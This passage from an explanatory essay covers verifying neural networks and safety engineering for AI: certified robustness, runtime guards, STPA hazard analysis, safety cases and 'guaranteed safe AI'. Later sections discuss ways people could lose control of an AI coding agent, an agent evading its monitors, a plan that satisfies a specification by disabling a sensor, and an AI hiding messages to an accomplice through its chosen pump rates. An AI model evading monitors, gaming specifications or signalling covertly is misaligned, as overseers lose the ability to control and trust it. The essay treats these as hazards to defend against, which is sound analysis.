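Proofs over real numbers can be relevant to real models, contrary to Hatfield-Dodds's conclusion that they are "completely irrelevant". Trained networks rarely contain such extreme constants, and there is a standard way to account for rounding. If rounding can change the output by at most $\delta$, then proving $y \ge c + \delta$ over the real numbers guarantees $y \ge c$ on the machine. In the two-ReLU example, $y$ was never below 0 and the claim was only that it stays above −0.5, so rounding would have to cause an error of more than 0.5 to make the claim false. Finding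 $\delta$ is difficult because it depends on the exact software and processor, since adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. PyRAT, which came third, allows for rounding when it runs on a conventional processor.

Rounding affects the solver's own calculations too. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error at intervals and rebuilt their equations if it exceeded one millionth, but they acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness. The competition's organisers also used to tolerate small errors, accepting counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a tiny amount. One tool could therefore prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers began to require a counterexample to meet the conditions exactly before it could overrule another tool's proof.

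### Randomised smoothing

Another approach, randomised smoothing, works without looking at the weights. A computer makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. A small change to the input barely alters the mix of noisy copies, so it can't much change how often each answer comes up.

Jeremy Cohen and colleagues worked out the exact guarantee in 2019. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the network gives the leading answer on a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies, with $p$ above one half. Then no change to the input smaller than

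$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the vote. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a share $p$ of a bell curve lies, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels.

Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly, so we have to estimate it from a sample. If the network classifies all of 1,000 noisy copies as "stop sign", we can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least 99.3%. That makes $R$ about 2.46 times $\sigma$, or 0.62 if $\sigma$ is 0.25 and brightness runs from 0 to 1. An attacker could reach this limit by making one pixel much brighter, or by changing each of the roughly 150,000 numbers in a VGG-16 image by less than half of one brightness level.

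The method works for networks of any size because it only has to run them, but its guarantee is weaker than a proof. There is a small chance that the sample was misleading, and the guarantee covers the vote, which may differ from the original network's answer. It also takes a thousand runs to answer one question. When a network is too large for them to verify exactly, two of the tools in the 2026 competition can use a different statistical method, conformal prediction, which also gives a weaker guarantee.

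### How far have proofs about language models got?

Language models are transformers, which are harder to verify than older designs of the same size. A transformer's attention mechanism sets how much each word influences the others by multiplying two lists of numbers that both depend on the input, then converting the results into shares that add up to one. Simple bounds on these products are loose because they are calculated as if the two lists were unrelated.

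In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a method that keeps track of what the two lists have in common and that the shares add up to one. They applied it to the smallest version (124 million weights) of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, to check whether the model would choose the same next word if the numbers representing the prompt shifted slightly. They could certify the choice for 45 of 50 prompts when they compared it with only the 20 most likely words, and for 20 of 50 when they compared it with the full vocabulary of about 50,000.

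This is impressive engineering, but the set $X$ is tiny. By the team's own calibration, the shifts are only 3–7% of the size needed to turn one word, or part of a word, into its nearest neighbour. So $X$ contains no text except the original prompt, and running GPT-2 on that prompt is enough to find out what comes next. The certificate shows that small numerical disturbances inside the model won't change the answer, but it doesn't cover a reworded question.

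These results are also weaker than strict proofs. The method approximates the network by a linear formula and must allow for the resulting error. The team had a formula that guarantees an upper limit on this error, but instead used a tighter estimate from samples, which they doubled for GPT-2 to be safe. They then attacked the certified cases and found no counterexample in 450 trials.

The computation needed rises steeply with the size of the network. On a version of GPT-2 with 355 million weights, checking only the second layer's behaviour on a single prompt took about 45 minutes. The method certified 41% of cases there, although attacks had failed to break 91%. Memory is also a limit because, according to Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, standard tools need all of a network's weights, and the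 matrices that describe its relaxation, to fit on a single graphics processor. They adapted techniques for training large models to spread this data across several processors, but the extra memory doesn't make the bounds tighter.

Hatfield-Dodds's claim therefore holds for the models he was talking about. The larger GPT-2 has roughly a tenth as many weights as a model he would call very small, and even for that GPT-2 the proofs cover nothing a user or regulator would ask about. The claim is false as a general statement about model weights. Solvers can prove or disprove detailed properties of networks with thousands or even millions of weights, often in under two minutes, and a network for collision avoidance or a power grid doesn't need billions.

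### Proofs built on an explanation

Solvers work on a network's weights without an explanation of what the weights do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find such explanations, which might make proofs shorter. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a method called compact proofs, in which a verifier takes the weights and an explanation of how they work, and returns a guaranteed minimum for the model's accuracy on a given range of inputs. The guarantee might be that the model is right at least 95% of the time, which is weaker than a claim about every input but often more realistic.

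*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tried this on very small transformers trained to pick out the largest number in a list. With four numbers per list and 64 possible values for each, there are about 17 million lists, and the simplest proof runs the model on all of them. If someone has found that the model attends most to the largest number and then copies it, a verifier could instead check that the larger value attracts more attention in each of the 4,096 pairs of values, and check the copying separately. In the experiments, more understanding led to shorter proofs. Poor explanations gave looser bounds on performance, so the bounds were also a useful test of the explanations.

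The researchers call the main obstacle "compounding structureless errors". No explanation accounts for everything the weights do, and a proof has to assume the worst about whatever is left unexplained. If ten parts of a model each contribute an unexplained error of up to 0.1, the proof must allow for a total of 1. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.3. A large model has many such parts, so the guaranteed accuracy could easily fall to zero. The researchers suggest settling for typical-case estimates, which would no longer be proofs.

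Explanations can also be less general than they look. Earlier researchers had identified two of GPT-2's attention heads, separate units within a layer, as detectors of repeated words. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 sentences containing a repeated name. They certified that one head kept its focus under tiny shifts of the input in all 60 sentences. They could certify this for the other head in only one sentence, and even without any shift, that head behaved as described in only 36. A proof that relied on the published description of the second head would fail for many inputs.

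### Who can write down "no harmful advice"?

Even if solvers became a million times faster, somebody would still have to define $X$ and $P$ to verify a medical chatbot. $X$ could be every conversation up to a certain length, which is an enormous but precise set. $P$ would have to express "gives no harmful advice" as a condition on the chatbot's output.

One of the competition's tasks was inspired by this problem. Its designers took questions that people might ask a medical chatbot and questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. They made several variations of each sentence by changing letters or words or by having a language model rephrase it. An existing language model turned each version into 30 numbers, and the designers drew the smallest box around the results for each sentence. The competing tools had to prove that a small network puts every point in the box into the same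 class as the original sentence, or find a counterexample. The two leading tools settled all 1,080 cases, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples.

These theorems fall far short of the goal that inspired them. The network classifies what users type, and its designers suggest using it as a filter in front of a larger system, so the proofs don't cover the larger system's advice. A rewording of the same question may fall outside the box. Many points inside the box don't correspond to any sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples may be inputs nobody could type. The model that turns sentences into numbers is unverified.

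Researchers could write conditions for the collision-avoidance networks because the networks give only five possible pieces of advice, and distances and angles determine which ones are dangerous. Whether a chatbot's advice is dangerous can depend on facts that aren't in the conversation. "You can take two more paracetamol" is fine for an adult who has had none today and dangerous for one who has already taken eight. If the user never mentions the eight tablets, the conversation and the answer are identical in both cases, so no condition on the text can distinguish the safe case from the dangerous one.

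A developer could train a second network to score answers for harm and define $P$ as a score below some threshold. This condition is precise, and a solver could prove that it holds for small enough networks. The proof would show only that the first network's answers always score below the threshold, which could include harmful answers that the second network scores too low.

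## Which other methods of safety-critical engineering carry over to machine learning?

A solver can prove that a collision-avoidance network gives acceptable advice in certain situations, but this doesn't show that aircraft following the advice will stay apart. An aircraft takes time to turn, and every turn changes the network's next input. Engineers have long had to make whole systems safe without proving everything about the parts. Their main methods are runtime assurance, hazard analysis, safety cases and certification, and some of these suit learned systems much better than others.

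### A guard around an unverified controller

In runtime assurance, a simple verified component monitors a complex unverified one and takes over before the system crosses a safety limit. To save electricity, the water company might use a neural network to set the tank's pump rate, up to 5 units per step. A verified guard would shut off the pump whenever the sensor reads 90 or more.

The original proof still holds because it assumed only that a running pump adds at most 5 units, which is true at every rate the network can set. The level therefore stays below 95. Nobody has to inspect the network, because the proof holds even if the network is badly trained or sabotaged. But the sensor must still be accurate, and the pump must follow the guard's command whenever it conflicts with the network's.

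The guard is classical software with a short specification, so engineers can verify it with the methods that worked for railways. Unlike most verified infrastructure software, it directly limits what an AI system can do.

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, in which a verified decision module switches between an unverified advanced controller and a verified baseline controller. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that the decision module can't just check whether the next state is safe, because physical systems have inertia. If the tank's pump took three steps to stop, it could add another 15 units after the guard acted, and the level could approach 110 in a tank that holds 100. The guard would have to act at 80 instead.

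This calculation is easy for a tank, but there is no general recipe for finding a safe baseline controller for something like a manoeuvring aircraft. Mehmood and colleagues therefore designed a "black-box" variant in which the backup needs no proof either:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. An unverified planner extends it into a sequence of commands that should leave the system permanently safe.
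3. The decision module simulates the whole sequence. If it is safe, the module stores it and carries out the first command.
4. If the sequence is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the module continues with the last safe sequence it stored.

The proof is an induction, like the one for the tank. The system starts with a safe plan and only replaces it with another safe plan, so it stays safe even if the controller and the planner are both wrong. This theorem would also hold for a decision module that rejected every new plan, just as CompCert's would hold for a compiler that rejected every program. A second theorem therefore shows that a good controller keeps full control if the planner and the decision module are good enough.

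Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16s flying towards each other across a circle. The backup planner used neural networks based on ACAS Xu, a system designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft. In a test with three aircraft using the networks alone, two passed within 175 feet of each other, where anything under 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision. Adding a decision module that required 1,500 feet of separation increased the closest pass to 1,602 feet. Fifteen aircraft stayed just over 1,500 feet apart by flying in a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

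The guard also interfered less than the networks did. The networks alone kept four aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, while the guarded system let them pass 1,600 feet apart and fly much straighter routes.

However, the decision module had an accurate model of the simulated aircraft, and real aircraft flying through gusts would not always match their model. The simulation could also be too slow. The team's laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. If it simulated 15 in turn, it could cover only about seven seconds of flight for each in the two seconds between decisions, while crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. A real system would probably need more processors or a simpler model.

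Mehmood and colleagues also suggest running the unverified controllers on separate hardware, so that they can't crash software the guard also uses. A verified kernel such as seL4 could provide similar separation on a single computer, as it did on the HACMS helicopter.

### Shields for systems that are still learning

A system trained by reinforcement learning makes many mistakes while it learns, which is unacceptable if it controls real equipment. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, put a "shield" between the learner and its surroundings from the start of training. The shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

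One of their examples is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. The learner opens and closes the inlet valve and must learn which water levels save energy. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres per second and must stay open for at least three seconds to limit wear. The shield never lets the valve open above 93 litres, because the level could rise by 6 litres before the valve closed again. The tank must not run dry either, so the shield opens the valve when the level gets too low.

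A computer finds such limits by solving a game. One player chooses the valve settings, and the other chooses the worst inflow and outflow the model allows. The shield blocks only the actions that would let the second player force the tank to overflow or run dry. The tank's game has 602 states, and the computer produced the shield in less than a second.

In a simulated driving task, the learner without a shield was still crashing at the end of the experiment, while the one with a shield never crashed and learned faster. In a submarine video game, the shield prevented all violations of two safety rules without changing the learner's performance. A shield that corrects unsafe choices has to stay on after training, because the learner may never learn to avoid those choices.

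The main limitation of shielding is that somebody must supply a model of which actions are unsafe and when. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that generates this model automatically, but its demonstrations use small grid worlds containing lava or a pursuer, where the program already includes all the rules. A water company has no program that includes all the rules for how its pipes and customers behave.

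Shields can also build on proofs about networks. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes a method by Corsi and colleagues that first uses verification to find the regions where a shield is needed. The paper also warns that some shields provide no guarantee because they rely on unverified safety functions.

### What is the safe fallback for a chatbot?

All these designs need a safe fallback. A pump can stop, a car can pull over, a drone can land, and an aircraft can circle until people intervene. Whether a fallback is safe depends on the system. Stopping a pump that fills a storage tank prevents an overflow, but stopping one that cools a nuclear reactor could cause a disaster.

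A chatbot's nearest equivalent is to refuse to answer. That is often harmless, but it can harm someone who needs to know what to do about an overdose. The guard also needs a rule for when to step in. The tank's guard can act on a reading of 90, but the question about paracetamol has no such threshold, and no simulation can predict what millions of different users will do with a piece of advice. Developers use other AI models to screen a chatbot's answers, but those models are also learned components, so the design lacks the simple verified part that made the tank safe.

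AI agents are a more promising case. A permission system can hold an agent's payment until a person approves it, and waiting is usually safe. Stopping an agent is less safe when it is halfway through moving a hospital's patient records to a new system. Engineers would have to design such tasks so that the agent can stop or reverse them at any point.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

A guard enforces only the limits that somebody has thought of, and hazard analysis is a way to find those limits. With traditional methods, engineers work out how each part of a system could fail and how likely that is. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that these methods miss accidents in which every part works as specified.

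Leveson and Thomas (2018) give the example of the Mars Polar Lander in *STPA Handbook*. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected a landing. Engineers knew that unfolding the legs would produce false signals, but the software's requirements didn't mention this. The software treated the false signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Proving that the software met its requirements would not have saved the spacecraft.

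Calculated probabilities can also mislead. The manufacturer of the Boeing 787's batteries calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. Slides on the website of IPA, a Japanese technology agency, list two battery fires in the first 52,000 hours, nearly 400 times the predicted rate. The aircraft had equipment to remove smoke, but a power unit switched it off in response to the failing battery. According to the slides, the software met all its requirements, but those requirements were inadequate.

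In a 2020 column in Communications of the ACM, Leveson wrote that she had seen hundreds of software-related accidents in 40 years, and that none resulted from faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. She thought formal verification would not have prevented any of them. This seriously challenges the expectation that proofs about code will prevent accidents. But with hindsight, people can describe almost any coding error as a missing requirement. Attackers also look for coding errors, such as the memory overflow that Claude found in libexpat, so we can infer little from her experience with accidents about the value of proofs against attacks.

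Leveson's alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, which treats safety as a problem of control. For the tank with a neural network, it could go like this:

1. Analysts identify the losses to prevent and the states that could lead to them. Here the loss is a flood, and the dangerous state is a level near 100.
2. They draw the control structure. The network sets the pump rate, the guard can cut the pump, the sensor informs both, and an engineer sets the cut-off.
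3. They ask when each action would be unsafe. An action can be missing, wrong for the situation, badly timed, or too long or short. Cutting the pump is no use if it happens too late.
4. They ask how this could happen. The sensor might read low, or the engineer might have raised the cut-off after customers complained about water pressure.
5. They turn the answers into requirements, such as that the sensor must never read more than 5 units low.

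The tank's proof needs the last requirement. At Taum Sauk, the fourth step would have prompted somebody to ask what could make the sensors read low, which might have drawn attention to the loose pipes. STPA therefore complements formal verification by helping people find the right specification and assumptions, though it doesn't guarantee that they will think of everything.

Leveson and Thomas report that in comparative studies, STPA found every scenario that older methods found and many more, with less time and money. They are promoting their own method, so studies by people with no stake in it would be more convincing.

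### Hazard analysis for AI

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's lessons to accidents involving AI. In 2016, a Tesla driver died when neither he nor the car's Autopilot braked for a truck crossing the road. American investigators found that the system was not designed to detect such a truck. It also allowed drivers to stop paying attention for long periods. Testing the vision system only on the tasks it was designed for would have missed both problems.

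Dobbe also discusses a scandal in the Netherlands, where the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a risk classification system. Many families fell into debt. Dobbe argues that a proper analysis would have considered what a false accusation does to a family and led to safeguards such as a proper right of appeal. However, Dobbe warns that these methods don't transfer straightforwardly to AI, because its flexibility makes it hard to model what could go wrong.

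One step of STPA is particularly hard to apply to trained networks, because analysts can't trace a bad command to a line of code. *RL-STPA* (2026) therefore argues that analysts must reinterpret the steps of STPA for systems trained by reinforcement learning. One cautious approach is to assume that the network could give any command at the worst moment, which is the assumption behind the tank's guard.

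The most detailed recent trial looked at an AI company instead of a model. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used public documents to reconstruct a generic company whose programmers work with an AI coding agent. They applied STPA and two related methods, and found several ways in which people could lose control of the agent's work:

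- An order to shut down the agent could come too late because a warning is stuck in a queue or approval takes too long.
- Monitoring software checks the agent's work after a session ends, so its warning may arrive after the company has already adopted the code.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code, which makes them less likely to judge the code independently.
- Public safety policies say who may expand a model's use before an audit, but not who may restrict it.

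Tests of the model alone would not reveal any of these problems. But Carlucci and colleagues had no access to a real company, so they couldn't confirm that the problems occur or estimate how likely they are. They acknowledge that other analysts might have found different hazards. One of their methods, which studies how everyday variations in work combine to cause accidents, assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the controls. An agent that tried to evade its monitors would violate that assumption.

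Another obstacle is that methods like STPA require experienced specialists and a lot of labour, so developers of machine learning products rarely use them (Hong 2025, *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*). Hong proposes that language models do part of the work under human supervision. Carlucci and colleagues used them to suggest possible accident scenarios, and caution that this can skew which risks people consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool and identifies further hazards. For instance, somebody could tamper with the description of a system to steer the analysis, or the tool could send out a report that still contains known errors.

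### Safety cases and the problem of bias

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. For the tank, the main claim might be that it won't overflow. This could rest on two smaller claims: that the level stays below 100 if the sensor reads at most 5 units low, and that the sensor never reads more than 5 units low. A formal proof supports the first, and inspection records support the second. A reviewer can challenge either claim or ask about something the argument leaves out, such as rain.

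Hobbs notes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015) that standards for railways and cars already required safety cases, and that medical regulators increasingly did too. Safety cases have since spread to AI. In August 2024 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced plans to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed. That November it published a template for "inability" arguments, which claim that a model can't do something dangerous, such as carry out a cyberattack.

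*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers could already write rudimentary safety cases, but that safety cases for future systems would probably require research breakthroughs. By March 2026, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), safety cases had become prominent in the policies of leading developers and in international research plans. Anthropic has also published reports that serve a similar purpose, on the risk that its models might commit sabotage.

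A developer can't rely on an inability argument once its model can do the dangerous thing. Claude Mythos Preview found several security flaws in the Linux kernel, so its developer can't claim that it is unable to find them. The developer must then argue that its safeguards will hold or that the model won't misuse its abilities. Formal verification can support the argument about safeguards, for example with a proof about the software that confines the model. It offers little help with the argument about misuse, because good intentions are even harder to specify than harmless advice.

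Safety cases also have a poor record in some industries. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, which found that the aircraft's safety case "missed the key dangers" and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool". The inquiry also blamed a "culture of paper safety", according to MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*.

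Leveson argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people whose job is to show that a system is safe will naturally look for evidence that it is. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes how an AI developer that wants to show that its model can't carry out cyberattacks may test it on tasks that are unlikely to bring out the ability.

Hobbs cites research suggesting that writing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible. In a 2020 study of safety cases, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins also took the concern seriously, but thought that some other criticisms rested on false premises, such as that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. They added that safety cases are like most safety activities in that nobody has established whether they work.

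Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist, asked in The System Safety Mailing List's *NYTimes* (2014) why the engineers who approve aircraft designs don't suffer badly from the same bias. They may well suffer badly from it. Dobbe reports that Boeing, under competitive pressure, bypassed certain checks on how new engines would affect the 737 MAX's automated controls, and two of the aircraft later crashed.

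A promising remedy is to have someone other than its writer challenge the argument in a safety case. In the process AISI described in February 2025, a red team reviews the safety case and either returns it to the writer with criticisms or passes it to the decision-maker. This should help most if the red team doesn't depend on the developer for its budget or next contract.

### Certifying software that nobody wrote line by line

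Aircraft makers who follow DO-178C, the standard for conventional airborne software, must trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and the code back to a requirement. Their tests must also exercise the different parts of the code. Both tasks are nearly meaningless for a neural network. No particular weight implements the requirement that a collision-avoidance network never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead. A single input can exercise nearly all the code that runs the network, whether the weights are safe or dangerous.

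A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, has worked on this problem since 2019. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) examines why developers can't reliably use the existing standards for machine learning. The committee then drafted a new standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* describes the development process at the core of the new standard.

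The newer approach adds evidence about training data and about how developers train and test a model. Suppose a network has to recognise runways in camera images, including in rain at dusk. Engineers can't trace this requirement to a weight, but they can show that the training data contain enough pictures taken in those conditions, and then test the network on separate pictures of the same kind. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls this approach "learning assurance". Its 2024 guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them, but not yet more autonomous ones. SAE Update (2024) reports that the committee compared its objectives with EASA's, and that EASA and its American counterpart were working to align their approaches.

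The International Organization for Standardization published a comparable document for cars, ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024. It covers training data, development and monitoring after release, and it requires an argument that the AI component is safe enough for its role in the vehicle. It is a publicly available specification, a step short of a full international standard.

Testing can provide only limited assurance. If a network makes no mistakes on 10,000 independent test pictures, one can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3 in 10,000. But regulators expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this with the same confidence by testing alone would take about three billion flight hours without a failure. A learned component in such a role therefore needs other protection, such as a proof over a range of inputs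 or a verified guard that can override it.

The aviation rules are still incomplete. The committee opened its draft for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). In slides from that month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026. In its 2025 schedule, EUROCAE planned companion reports on human factors and information security for the end of 2026, and another for June 2027 on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on more detailed specifications based on its guidance.

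These standards work best when developers can describe the conditions in which a system will operate. For a runway camera, they can list the weather, the lighting and the types of runway, and check whether the data cover them. Nobody can make such a list for a general-purpose language model, because its users can ask it about anything.

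## Can a proof cover what an AI system does in the physical world?

The standards for cars and aircraft accept evidence that a learned component is probably good enough. Supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI would go further, using a powerful AI system's outputs only after a program has checked a proof, or some other quantitative guarantee, that the outputs are safe. "Safe" refers to what happens in the world, such as whether a tank overflows, and not only to the numbers a network produces. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named the approach. Its 17 co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers.

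### World model, specification and verifier

The approach has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier guarantees that the system, or one of its outputs, meets the specification according to the world model.

Suppose the water company lets an AI system plan each day's pumping so that it can buy electricity when it is cheap. The world model is the four rules that describe the tank, and the specification is that the level stays below 95. The process could work like this:

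1. The AI system submits a plan, such as running the pump at full rate after midnight whenever the sensor reads below 90, together with a proof that the level stays below 95.
2. A gatekeeper, which here is a small trusted program, checks the proof.
3. If the proof is valid, the gatekeeper passes the plan to the pump. Otherwise the pump follows a simple backup rule.
4. While the plan runs, a monitor compares the sensor's readings with what the world model allows, and switches to the backup rule if they conflict.

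The tank's guard enforced one fixed limit, whereas a gatekeeper can accept any plan that has a valid proof, including plans no engineer thought of. The program that checks the proofs can be very small. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) mention one with 300 lines of Python. They would let AI write the code and the proofs, but never the checker.

Their own proposal is more sweeping. Tamper-resistant hardware would check for a proof before a dangerous device did anything, so a processor would not run an uncertified program and a plane would not fly into a building. They also expect that most of the powerful systems in use would not be neural networks. AI would discover how to do a task, and other tools would turn what it had learned into ordinary code that people could verify. Dalrymple and colleagues don't require this conversion, since their approach can leave the network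 as it is and check what it produces.

They also accept guarantees weaker than a proof, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm. They rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, with informal testing near the bottom, and consider only levels 8 to 10 strong enough. They rank world models on a separate scale, where a trained simulator that nobody can interpret is at level 1 and a model verified against the laws of physics is at level 4. Even a top-ranked proof gives little assurance if it relies on a world model ranked at the bottom.

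### Does the world model have to be exact?

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the approach, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that nobody can turn the relevant parts of the world into symbols accurately enough. His example is the Perseverance rover, whose engineers used formal verification to check its landing software. The verification did not cover how the parachute or the Martian wind would behave. Dickson cites figures suggesting that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for a fifth of the risk. On those figures, about 40% of missions would still fail even with perfect software.

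Hatfield-Dodds similarly thinks a world model only moves the problem, because somebody must then show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong.

Nora Ammann, another of the 17 co-authors, answers that the model has to be sound but not exact. It can leave a quantity open within limits, as long as the real value always falls inside them. The repair for the tank's bad sensor already worked this way. If the sensor reads at most 10 units too low, a cut-off of 80 ensures that

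$$x_t < 80 + 10 + 5 = 95$$

at every step, whatever the sensor's actual error on a given day. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour in the same way. The model would include every way people might act, without trying to predict which one they will choose.

But allowing for a larger sensor error limits what the pump can do. To keep the level below 95 with a sensor error of up to $e$, the pump must stop at a reading no higher than $90 - e$. For an error of 50, it must stop at a reading of 40. If the sensor is in fact accurate, the pump can never raise the level beyond 45, so more than half the tank goes unused. For an error of 90, the pump can never run. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that anyone can build models of complicated systems that are sound but still permit something useful.

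One of Ammann's own examples shows why this is difficult. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the rubber on the bat with three extra springs. This crude model was good enough for the robot to beat many human players. But as Ammann acknowledges, the model had no certified limit on its error. A guarantee needs a sound model, and even a very useful model may not be sound.

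### Who vouches for the figure of 10?

An inspector with a measuring rod has to confirm that the sensor never reads more than 10 units too low. If 1,000 independent checks find no larger error, the company can be 95% confident that such errors occur less than 0.3% of the time. This doesn't prove that they never occur, and it applies only to the sensor as it was during the inspection. At Taum Sauk, the sensors began to read too low when their pipes shifted after installation.

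A second sensor helps if it fails independently of the first. Two sensors that each fail one time in 1,000 would then fail together one time in a million. But two sensors in the same loose pipe would drift together, so the second would add almost nothing.

Dalrymple and colleagues show how to include doubts about the model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a property proved for $n$ steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

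$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

Suppose the tank's controller takes one step a minute and $\varepsilon$ is one in a million. The guarantee is then 99.86% for a day but only 59% for a year, which has 525,600 minutes. One of their suggestions is to approve an AI system for a limited period and verify it again before each renewal. This shortens the proof, but it makes the tank safer only if somebody also re-examines the sensor. Otherwise, 365 daily approvals still guarantee only 59% for the year.

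They also recommend monitoring a system for signs that its world model is wrong. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea, but thinks it would be pointless if anyone really had a guarantee. Monitoring is compatible with a guarantee, because the guarantee holds only if the world model is right, and monitoring can help detect when it isn't.

A deliberately loose model, however, gives the monitor less to check. Suppose the pump adds 5 units and the reading doesn't change. The sensor may be stuck, or customers may have used 5 units, and the tank's model allows both. The engineers could tell the difference by adding a meter to the outlet pipe, but then somebody would have to confirm that the meter works. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise the problem, and their list of research challenges includes provably valid sensors and formal models of how hardware detects tampering.

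Dalrymple and colleagues have two further replies to the general objection. One is that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reply. A developer who tests a network on 10,000 pictures of runways also assumes that future runways will resemble the pictures, but may never write that assumption down.

Their other reply is less convincing. They argue that an AI system capable of taking over would have to predict the world well enough to carry out complicated plans, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But a model good enough for one plan to succeed needn't be good enough for a guarantee, which has to cover every route to harm.

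### Forbidden states

Critics also doubt that anyone can specify safety. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that safety is very hard to specify for a chatbot. They consider instead requiring that a chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to extract a network's beliefs.

Ammann replies that many valuable uses don't need a definition of harm. Engineers can list the states a system must never enter and treat good performance as a separate requirement. For a power grid, they could forbid excessive voltages and overloaded lines. Operators already work with numerical limits on both.

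Engineers still have to write the list carefully, because cutting off every customer would keep all the lines below their limits, just as never running the pump keeps the tank from overflowing. So they must also forbid blackouts, and decide whether a hospital may lose power to save the rest of the grid.

A capable AI system makes such gaps more dangerous because it searches for plans that score well. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people use it as a target. If the specification for the tank required only that the sensor's reading stay below 95, a plan that disabled the sensor would satisfy it. So the specification has to refer to the water itself, which makes the proof depend again on how the reading relates to the water.

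Harm outside the system is even harder to rule out. A commenter who supports verified code pointed out that a programmer can prove a program resists attack, but can hardly prove it will never trigger an unknown fault in somebody else's database. Such a proof would have to describe every database the program might contact, including undiscovered faults. This problem doesn't arise for the grid's forbidden states because they are all within the grid.

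A plan that meets a good specification can still carry a hidden message. If the AI system can choose among six pump rates every minute, an accomplice who watches the pump's electricity meter could receive about 2.6 bits a minute, or about 465 bytes a day. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the proposed answer is the only one that meets the requirements. The AI system could then only give that answer or decline, which would convey at most one bit. Few practical tasks have only one acceptable answer, so she would also accept a looser limit on how much the choice can reveal.

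### What did the DNA proposal mean?

The longest-running misunderstanding is about machines that make DNA to order. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that such machines "would not operate without a proof of safety". They also wanted AI systems for biochemical design to release only designs that were provably safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean that a machine would have to prove a DNA sequence harmless, and estimated that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson objected on similar grounds.

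Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had assumed a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and had never proposed an automatic test of which sequences are safe. The machine would only have to refuse any sequence not on the list, even if a rogue AI system ordered it.

Dalrymple and colleagues' paper gives each side some support. It describes synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, which only requires comparing orders with a list. But in one of its worked examples, an AI agent verifies whether the risk from a given sequence stays below a set limit, which requires a model of how molecules cause disease.

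Engineers already know how to pursue a proof that a machine follows a list, because it concerns classical software and tamper-resistant hardware. The board must then judge the biology, and no proof covers that judgement. A list of permitted sequences would delay harmless research until the board approved it, while a list of forbidden ones would let through any danger the board hadn't foreseen.

### Undecidable in general, provable in particular

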